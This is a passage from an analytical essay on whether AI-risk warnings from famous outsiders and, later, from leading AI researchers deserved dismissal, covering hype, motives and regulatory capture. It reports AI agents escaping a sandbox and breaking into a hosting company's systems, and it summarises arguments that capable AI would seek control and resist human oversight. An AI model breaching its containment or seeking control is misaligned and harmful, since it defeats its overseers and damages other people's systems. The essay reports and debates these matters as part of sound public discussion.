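AI researchers had lost their funding before. Galanos's (2023) doctoral thesis on hype in the field, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, dates the two "AI winters" to the mid-1970s and the early 1990s. Before the second, Roger Schank and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned the business world that enthusiasm had got out of control. According to the reference article *AI winter*, the industry began to collapse three years after their warning, partly because developers had promised too much.

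LeCun had this history in mind in 2013, when he wrote in an open letter to the media that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because of hype. The psychologist Gary Marcus quoted the letter in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014), which attacked a *New York Times* story about brain-like computer chips. LeCun wrote the letter before Hawking and Musk gave their warnings, and he was complaining about people who made wild claims, often to impress investors.

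LeCun explained the damage more fully in a 2015 interview with Lee Gomes of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. In the extracts in Nicholas Carr's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said his least favourite description of deep learning was "It works just like the brain". He thought such talk persuaded funding agencies, customers and investors that researchers were "on the cusp of building systems that are as powerful as the brain" (quoted by Galanos), and that researchers would lose their financial support when the systems fell short.

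A warning could do the same damage. Because Musk's deleted comment gave a timeframe of five to ten years, an investor who believed it might reasonably have concluded that AI was about to become very powerful and put money into companies that could not deliver. Gates spoke of decades, so people who believed him had no reason to expect a breakthrough product within a year.

The claims that preceded the earlier AI winters also came largely from insiders. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Hans Moravec's recollection that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, started Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The Gradient's *An epidemic of AI misinformation* recounts that in 1966 MIT's AI laboratory assigned Gerald Sussman to solve computer vision in a summer.

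Insiders still have reasons to exaggerate, though their credentials may help them recognise exaggeration. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, and many admitted that they often had to promise slightly too much to win funding. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common this is, but people who admit to something unflattering are usually telling the truth. Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, told one of the field's main conferences in 2020 that it had "a culture of immodesty in which overselling is the norm".

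### Boasts and warnings

LeCun made a very similar claim about attention against a fellow builder of AI. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 15 May 2014, two weeks after Hawking's article in the *Independent*, he said that the AI company Numenta had received far more publicity than it deserved because its founder, Jeff Hawkins, was a Silicon Valley celebrity. He also called Vicarious "mostly hype". FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* collects his replies. Eight months later, *Popular Science* presented the founders of Vicarious, alongside LeCun, as the genuine researchers who knew better than Gates.

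He also told readers that if a company said it had software "just like the human brain", they should ask what error rate it got on MNIST or ImageNet, two standard tests of recognising handwritten digits and objects in photographs. This is a good check, because a company that has such software can run it today. It doesn't work on the *Independent* article, which didn't claim to have built anything. To show that a warning is hype, a critic needs an argument about AI showing that the warning exaggerates what AI can do now, or how near or likely the danger is. Pointing out that the speaker is famous doesn't show this.

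LeCun did not treat all talk of the distant future as hype. In the 2015 interview he said that people in the position of Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's founders had to prepare for where technology was going in the long run, and would inevitably ask about the distant future. He was more critical of Kurzweil, who he said had contributed nothing to the science of AI.

Michael Jordan of Berkeley, one of the most respected authorities on machine learning, gave an interview to *IEEE Spectrum* on 3 October 2014, three weeks before Musk talked about summoning a demon. In the interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), he complained that the media sometimes exaggerated what researchers had achieved. Gomes, the interviewer, objected that academics were often desperate for coverage, and Jordan agreed: "Yes, it's a partnership." He predicted a "big-data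 winter" within two to five years, in which companies that had overpromised would fail and good projects would lose their funding too.

Jordan then found that the press could also exaggerate a sceptic's views. The headline used the word "delusions" about big data, and he protested in a blog post that he thought big data was transforming society. Lev-Ari (2014) reprinted the post in *Michael I. Jordan*. Bob (2014), a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, took this as a reason to mistrust journalists. Gomes replied under the post that Jordan had seen and approved everything except the headline and the opening paragraph.

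Jordan's remark in the post about his own expertise matters more for the credentials objection. Gomes had asked him about the singularity and quantum computing, which Jordan called areas where "no one in their right mind will imagine that I'm an expert". If Jordan was not an expert on the singularity despite his distinguished career in machine learning, critics who quoted "actual AI researchers" on superintelligence were wrong to assume that such a career is enough to make someone an expert on the subject.

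His forecasts have not held up well. The big-data winter did not arrive by 2019. In June 2017 he was still describing "enormous hype of deep learning", and he thought human language was too complex for chatbots to master with deep learning methods, according to Fortune (2017). Chatbots built with those methods now handle language well. A complaint about hype includes a forecast that the technology will fall short of expectations, and insiders have often been wrong about that.

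LeCun has continued to criticise both sides. In a post, LeCun (2023) praised a paper that coined the word "criti-hype" for work that exaggerates a technology's dangers and builds on its promoters' boasts. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that the industry had staked hundreds of billions on large language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He has been consistent, but he also has a financial interest, since his new company has raised over $1 billion to pursue a different approach.

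### Twitter after late 2014

The famous warnings seem to have changed what people said about AI. Two researchers who analysed Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 found that talk of existential risk became popular after the last quarter of 2014, and that people who associated AI with risk were mostly thinking of existential risk. They attributed the change to public statements by prominent people, because no disaster had caused it. In that quarter, Musk made his remark about the demon and posted his deleted comment, and Hawking spoke to the BBC. In December, two writers for the World Economic Forum described the media as "buzzing" with the subject.

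The researchers used a theory called the social amplification of risk, in which journalists, institutions and ordinary people strengthen or weaken a signal of danger as they pass it on. The reaction can have effects of its own, such as new laws or a loss of trust, which may be larger than the original harm. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, people were reacting to an event, whereas with AI they were reacting to what somebody had said. The effects of the reaction to AI included new research institutes and a White House policy initiative.

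The timing fits this account, but it also fits others. Bostrom's book had just come out, and Brooks, Russell and Etzioni all published on the subject in the same three months. Some of the posts may have come from people who had read a sceptic's reply. The researchers acknowledged that reconstructing how the message spread would take a further study of the network. Without one, nobody can say how much of the change was due to Musk and how much to the book or the argument that followed.

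They also call the people behind the change "experts". Beth Singler, who studies how people imagine AI, describes Musk in *29 scientists* (2018) as an "AI influencer (if not exactly AI scientist)". Anyone who counts Musk as an AI expert cannot use the same figures to show that outsiders had displaced the experts.

Such figures also can't show whether the warnings were true. People may talk more about a danger because it is growing or because somebody famous has mentioned it, and a count of posts looks the same in both cases. A thousand people who repeat Musk's tweet add no evidence for it, just as the followers of Goldman's guru add none for what he says. The lack of a disaster doesn't count against the warnings either. Human extinction would leave nobody to discuss it afterwards, so any debate about it has to begin with someone's opinion.

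### The "expanding experts"

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) examines more directly who was heard. Its "expanding experts" are prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs whose expertise in other fields is "undeniable" but whose knowledge of AI is "questionable". Galanos followed their warnings through the press from 2014 to 2018 and into policy documents of the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from these debates and recommended bringing them into policymaking. According to the later thesis, 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking by name.

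The thesis also has an example from outside the original three. In 2018 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote in *The Atlantic* that human society was unprepared for the rise of AI. Etzioni asked on Twitter whether Kissinger would like to hear Etzioni's thoughts about the Vietnam War. This version of the credentials objection did not spread far. Kissinger's article spread in several languages, the American defence secretary took notice of it, and Scotland's first minister recommended it to her followers. This is good evidence for the first half of the attention claim, that fame gets people a hearing that knowledge of AI does not.

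But the finding that AI experts were absent needs some qualification. Russell co-wrote the article that began the debate. Brooks, Etzioni, Littman, LeCun, Ng and Bengio replied in essays or interviews within a year or so, and widely read newspapers and magazines carried several of their replies. Galanos discusses both Russell and Brooks, but treats Russell mainly as an insider who allied himself with a famous outsider. Kissinger found allies too, and wrote his next article with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

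People from AI companies could also reach officials. In July 2016 the White House and New York University hosted a symposium at which Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI the same year. Neither Crawford nor Whittaker was a specialist in Galanos's sense, meaning someone who does the technical work of building AI. Galanos may well be right that few such specialists appear in the policy documents, but their employers did have access to officials.

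It is also unclear whether anyone kept the specialists out. In a reply to Kissinger that Galanos quotes, LeCun said that serious scientists avoided speculating about the future to protect their credibility, and he saw "nothing wrong with that". If he was right, the outsiders were partly filling a gap that insiders had left, and insiders who think it improper to discuss superintelligence in public can't reasonably complain that only outsiders discuss it.

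Reporters did choose whom to quote, though, and a focus on outsiders can crowd out experts who agree with them as well as those who don't. Some people who worried about AI joined the sceptics in objecting to this focus. In May 2015, Krakovna complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. Her institute was on their side, but she wanted readers to hear from AI researchers who shared the concern.

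### Whether listeners discount the speaker

Fame would do little harm if audiences took it into account. In the classic experiment on this, published in 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on four topics, including whether building an atomic submarine was feasible. Students who read the same article saw different sources for it. Some saw the submarine article credited to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others saw it credited to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

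The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source. But they changed their opinions in the article's direction more than twice as often when they had reason to trust the source. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, because students now agreed less with the trusted sources and more with the others. They seemed to remember the argument but no longer connect it with the person who made it.

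The immediate result suggests that people take the source into account. The later result is more worrying for anyone who hopes they will discount a celebrity's claims. A reader of the BBC interview might at first have noted that Hawking was a physicist, not an AI expert, but a month later remembered only his warning that AI could end the human race. But psychologists have not always reproduced the delayed effect, so it is weak support for the attention claim.

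The experiment also doesn't compare experts on a subject with experts from another field, which is the distinction the credentials objection depends on. American students in 1951 would have thought *Pravda* dishonest as well as ignorant, so their reaction doesn't separate the effect of relevant knowledge from that of trust. Oppenheimer was also writing about atomic power, a subject within his expertise as a physicist, while AI was outside Hawking's. A better test would attribute the same warning to a famous AI researcher, an obscure AI researcher, a famous physicist and an obscure physicist. If the attention claim is right, the speaker's fame should change more minds than the speaker's field does.

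### Money, regulation and present harms

The AI winter did not come. Galanos cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that companies such as Google and Baidu spent between $20 billion and $30 billion on AI in 2016, and that outside investment had more than tripled since 2013. Even LeCun, when he attacked the industry in 2026, assumed that it had hundreds of billions to spend.

Galanos suggests that the warnings may have helped to attract money, and cites marketing research which found that bad publicity can increase sales of a little-known product by making people aware of it. Warnings that AI might destroy humanity do make it sound powerful. But AI was also improving rapidly in those years, and investors could see that without Hawking's help. LeCun may yet be right that the industry is investing in the wrong method. If the industry does collapse, it will be hard to blame warnings that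 Hawking, Musk and Gates gave more than a decade earlier.

The evidence on regulation is more mixed. Musk asked for it in 2014 and again in 2017, and officials did cite the "expanding experts" in their documents. But Galanos also concluded in the thesis that governments had come to treat AI as a limited set of technical tools, far from the old ambition of building a thinking machine. If that is correct, officials quoted the warnings but then made policy about those tools instead. Zuckerberg's fear that panic would deprive people of useful AI had not come true by then.

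The complaint about present harms came from people who worked on them. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who studied bias in software that analyses faces, counted six black people at a 2016 conference with an estimated 8,500 participants. She then wrote on Facebook that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community". Her objection was about priorities, not Hawking's lack of qualifications. She was saying that insiders, too, were overlooking people their systems could hurt.

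The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about AI's present harms. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but did not make them less concerned about present harms. In every group, people remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

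This is the best evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. Older surveys are consistent with it. Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, surveyed about 1,000 people in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2021, and found steady concern about AI's risks, with 86 per cent worried about the dehumanisation of services. By then, existential risk had been a popular theme on Twitter for several years.

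Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment read a few headlines, which is not the same as living through years of coverage. The experiment also measured the concern of ordinary people, who can worry about two things at once, while editors and officials have limited space and time. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on biased hiring software, even if its members care about both.

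## What happened to the objection when leading AI researchers gave the same warning

Since 2023, some of the most distinguished people in AI have given much the same warning as Hawking, Musk and Gates. This allows a rough test of the credentials objection. Anyone who dismissed the earlier warnings because the speakers did not work in AI should have become more receptive once people in the field agreed with them. The test is only rough because AI also improved enormously between 2014 and 2023, so critics who changed their minds may have been persuaded by that progress rather than by the researchers' expertise.

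### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

In January 2015 *Popular Science* presented Yoshua Bengio as one of the genuine researchers who knew better than Gates. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explained how he came to share the worry. He used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably be too unlike existing systems for anyone to design safety measures yet. He read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument about machines with the wrong objectives, but the danger seemed remote and he carried on with his work.

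When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more struck by its unexpected command of language. Its successor, GPT-4, was better at reasoning. Bengio thought its developers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only trained it for longer, with more computing power or better data. If so, the field needed fewer new ideas than he had supposed. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

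Russell had been saying this since 2014, so the main thing that changed for Bengio was the date. But Bengio also wrote that he had earlier been "looking the other way", because it is painful for a researcher to think that his life's work might do great harm. This weakens the majority claim as critics made it in 2015, since an expert may be unworried because he has avoided thinking about a danger rather than because he has examined and rejected it. However, Bengio's account is one man's memory of his own motives, and people who have changed their minds often judge their former selves harshly.

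Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and LeCun for their work on deep learning. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he left partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had previously thought machines would take another 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people, according to The Milsource's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the "Godfather of AI," leave Google?* (2023).

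Hinton had long thought that computer models were less powerful than brains, but he now saw that they have one great advantage. Many copies of the same model can run on different machines and share whatever any of them learns. A person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly, in words, and Bengio puts the capacity of speech at 39 bits a second. Even if each copy learned no more from an experience than a person does, ten thousand copies could pool what they learned and know far more than anyone alive.

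That doesn't make a machine dangerous, but Hinton had a second argument, about control. He argued that people will want AI systems that can set their own subgoals, and that such a system will soon discover that having more control helps with almost any goal. Russell made this argument about self-preservation and resources in 2014. Hinton's comparison between digital and biological minds also resembles what Hawking told the BBC, although Hawking's point was that humans evolve slowly and Hinton's was that they communicate slowly. Hinton has as much authority as anybody on how neural networks learn. His career gives him less authority on what a very capable machine would choose to do, so listeners still have to consider his reasoning on that part.

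### A new reply to a new set of speakers

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Bengio; Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook; and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard work on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

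Scott Alexander's 2015 list named ten living researchers. The new list was far longer and more eminent, but neither list could show how common the worry was. A signature is also weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed about how to respond to a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Two AI researchers with the same estimate could likewise disagree about whether to sign.

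Objecting that these people did not work in AI would have been absurd, so critics questioned their motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to AI executives' requests for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then helped to write it. The newspaper also repeated its columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March that apocalyptic talk about AI's power was good marketing for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

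The marketing charge is that the warnings help sell AI, by implying that a product which might end the world must be good enough to buy. The other charge is regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that suit them, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Like the objection to Hawking's training, both charges only weaken the reason to trust the speaker, so even if they are true of Altman, they are not evidence that AI is safe. Neither fits Hinton well, since he left his job at Google and said he wanted to be free to speak.

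Other critics doubted whether even the best AI researchers know which dangers matter. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that the writer Alex Reisner criticized Bengio for talking about harms several years away while barely mentioning fake videos or chatbots' effects on mental health. It also describes a speech by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?", in which she warned that researchers were so focused on details that they were missing the larger problem. A researcher can know how to build a neural network without knowing how voters, schools or armies will respond to it.

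This doubt is a fair extension of the original objection, and Bengio partly agrees with it. He wrote that AI researchers are used to running experiments, whereas nobody has experience with machines cleverer than people, so forecasting their effects requires reasoning more like social scientists. But if skill in deep learning isn't enough of a qualification, Bengio was no more qualified to reassure the public in 2015 than to warn it in 2023. Anyone who accepts the doubt can't consistently cite the "actual AI researchers" whom Naam and Sofge quoted.

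### LeCun's answer

LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement, as IT Brew (2023) noted, and neither did any leader of Meta, where he worked. By October 2026 he was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who was not deeply worried about AI. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* after a summer in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed.

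LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped them. But his reassurance that they were doing what they had been asked to do is very close to the problem Russell described. Russell's self-driving car also does exactly what somebody asked when it reaches the airport at 180 miles an hour. LeCun and Russell disagree about whether engineers can be relied on to build the necessary limits every time, and the incident shows that a leading company failed to do so at least once.

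LeCun gave more of his reasons in Seoul that month, according to Park's (2026) report for the Korean site iNews24, *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, and that it does not understand the physical world well enough to control humanity. He also thought that AI would improve gradually in many fields, so no system could suddenly appear with superhuman powers and take over. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

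These arguments are about AI, and anyone can assess them without knowing who LeCun is. The argument about gradual progress is the strongest, because people would have time to notice and correct faults. It is weaker if AI systems take over AI research, which is largely mathematics and software, the two exceptions he allowed. The comparison with aircraft supports him only if somebody enforces the standards, since flying is safe because manufacturers have to satisfy regulators before their aircraft may carry passengers.

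LeCun had used the credentials objection in 2015, when he remarked that most people asking about self-reprogramming machines were not computer scientists. He could not use it against Hinton or Bengio, but his main reasons had never depended on it. In 2015 he thought even a very unlikely AI uprising called for precautions, but by 2026 he had "zero concerns".

LeCun also questioned motives. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, and he called Amodei "completely deluded". In November he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers so that open models, which anyone can download and modify, would become illegal and "he would stay in control". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports this along with Anthropic's insistence that it had never sought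 a ban. Amodei could be both deluded and scheming, but showing that he is deluded would not show that he is scheming. LeCun also described the warnings as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which is hard to reconcile with Merchant's explanation of why executives give them.

### Musk as a competitor

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Bengio and more than 27,000 others had also signed it by early May. The Los Angeles Times recalled that soon after the letter came out, Musk was reported to be backing a ChatGPT rival called "TruthGPT". He later founded the AI company xAI.

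Musk was now in charge of people who built AI, so it no longer made much sense to call him an outsider. But people could easily suspect him of wanting a pause so that his own company could catch up. He had little to gain by frightening people about AI in 2014, but in 2023 he had a good deal to gain if his competitors stopped work. That is a sound reason to give his support for the letter less weight, but it doesn't apply to Bengio's support.

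Musk's new job did not necessarily improve his understanding of AI, since someone can run an AI company without being a good judge of AI research. OpenAI's president still criticized his technical judgment when testifying against him in 2026. Critics could therefore have kept the old objection to Musk, but they had less use for it because the new one was simpler and did not require anyone to assess what he knew.

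Musk's decision to build AI doesn't show that he never meant his warnings, though some people took it that way. He may have thought that somebody would build it anyway and that he would be more careful. Hinton gave a similar explanation of his own career, and was more honest about its weakness: "I console myself with the normal excuse". Musk's company was notably absent from the employees' letter of July 2026, but in September he backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for slower AI development.

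### Where the original objection came back

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, the political strategist Steve Bannon and some entertainers. Several news organisations put the royal couple in their headlines.

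Nobody should think superintelligence more dangerous because Prince Harry does, so the credentials objection applies to him even better than it did to Hawking. But dismissing the prince does not answer Hinton, just as pointing out that Hawking studied black holes did not answer Russell, his co-author. The statement also made political demands, including one for public consent. Citizens need no training in computer science to have a say in those, and the prince's support is evidence about who wants a ban.

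The objection is harder to answer for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years but never attended high school or university. Critics still hold this against him. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a former Google engineer, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the claim in its title. Yudkowsky has published his reasoning at length, so readers who can follow it have little need to consider his schooling. Others may reasonably ask what qualified people think, and Hinton and Bengio agree with him that machines could escape human control with catastrophic results.

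They do not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. He thinks the chance of such an outcome is close to 100 per cent if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, while most AI researchers in surveys put it far below 50 per cent. A lay reader has good reason to doubt his confidence because so many informed people disagree, and the same would be true of an equally certain professor. Yudkowsky's lack of a degree adds very little, and critics who mention only that leave out the better objection.

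### The employees' letter and "regulatory capture"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing such development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

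The signers were probably as well qualified as anyone to judge how fast AI was improving, but they were a small part of the labs' workforce. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted a count comparing early signatures with LinkedIn staff numbers. About one in ten Anthropic employees had signed (546 people), compared with one in thirty at OpenAI (350) and one in fifty at Google DeepMind (199).

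The staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and many who agreed may not have signed on the first day, so these shares are not evidence that most staff disagreed. Half of these signatures came from one company, whose management supported the letter. Soares thought the wording was too soft because people with very different fears could sign a sentence about "emerging risks". Mowshowitz agreed that it was ambiguous but thought this was necessary to get so many signatures.

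Critics had been questioning the companies' motives for some time. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). That October David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he acknowledged that the company's reasons might be ideological. When the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, set off new alarm in September, Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Taken together,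 these objections would discount a warning from any employee, whether they stayed at the company or left.

Sacks made a much better argument on 30 November 2026. Amodei had just proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks again called this regulatory capture, but this time he explained how it would work. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that the rules imposed fixed costs that a large laboratory could absorb but makers of small custom models could not. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* adds that he objected to applying the rules to models trained with 10²⁵ operations, because the leading models use about 10²⁷. The rules could therefore cover a company whose model was trained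 with a hundredth of the computing used for the leading ones.

If the cutoff is too low, Congress can raise it, and if Anthropic fought that change without a good reason, that would be evidence for Sacks's charge. Safety advocates do have a reason to include smaller models, since people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading companies down (Fortune (2026)). But even if the law would help Anthropic, that would be a fault in the law and would not show that AI is safe.

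Sacks does not do AI research either. By the standard *Popular Science* applied to Gates, Sacks's opinion of the danger should count for nothing against that of OpenAI's chief scientist. He is better qualified to discuss what regulation costs a small company, and that is the strongest part of his case.

### What self-interest can explain

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, used the same premise as Sacks to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he thought that a company winning a commercial race could not be trusted to restrain itself, however sincere its head might be, and he wanted regulators with the power to punish. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay selling Anthropic's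 shares to the public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, likewise thought that the laboratories might both sincerely want a slower pace and benefit from it.

The share sale is a fair point against Amodei, since people who fear a technology usually don't raise money to build more of it. But he also said Anthropic had delayed a stage of training its next model by six weeks and postponed some releases. This was a real sacrifice, though a small one for a company about to go public. His actions suggest he believed in the danger and did not want to lose the race, but we can't judge from either belief how great the danger is.

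Scott Alexander, who had answered the credentials objection in 2015, answered the charge of self-interest in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that researchers outside the companies were just as worried as those inside, and that the executives had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Altman, for instance, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced. Alexander also thought that frightening the public would be a very stupid way to sell a product.

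His first argument is the best because it doesn't depend on the executives. He cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Academics can have interests too. Bengio is promoting a safer kind of AI that has no goals of its own, and a worried public is more likely to pay for it. But his interest is very different from Altman's. The second argument suggests that Altman didn't invent his fear for OpenAI's benefit, but his later proposals could still have been selfish, since somebody can sincerely hold a belief for years and then find a profitable use for it.

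### Pretext or a different doubt

One reading is that the credentials objection was always a pretext. Critics dismissed physicists and businessmen for knowing too little about AI, and later dismissed its builders for having too much money in it or knowing too little about society. Alexander complained in 2015 that critics who distrusted both outsiders and self-selected experts had ruled out trusting anyone, and the later replies made his complaint more plausible. The treatment of conflicts of interest also supports this reading. In 2015 *Popular Science* relied on researchers at Facebook and Vicarious, whose employers would have suffered if the public had become afraid of AI, without treating those jobs as a reason to doubt them. After 2023, working for an AI company became a standard reason to doubt a warning.

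The other reading is that critics could honestly change their objection because different speakers warrant different doubts. Hawking had nothing to sell but knew little about AI, so it was sensible to ask how he knew. Altman knows a great deal about AI, but he also has a great deal to sell, which makes it sensible to ask what he stands to gain.

To show that the objection was a pretext, one would have to find people who replaced it with another reason but kept the same conclusion. Mostly, different people made each argument. Sofge and Naam made the credentials objection in 2015, and Kantrowitz, Merchant and Sacks raised the question of motives years later. LeCun took part in both debates, but he gave substantive reasons throughout. Bengio had expected human-level AI to be far away and changed his mind when he saw evidence that it was not, as the second reading would predict of an honest sceptic.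 The objection may still have been a pretext for particular critics, but it is unfair to hold each of them responsible for what the others said.

Bengio's and Hinton's changes of mind also don't show that Hawking, Musk and Gates had good grounds for their warnings in 2014 and 2015, because the two researchers were responding largely to language models that did not exist then. A warning can turn out to be right even if the person who gave it had poor reasons. Hawking's article with Russell had the best grounds, because it contained an argument about control that readers could have accepted at the time and that Bengio later accepted. Musk gave a date that turned out to be wrong, and Gates gave almost no reasons.
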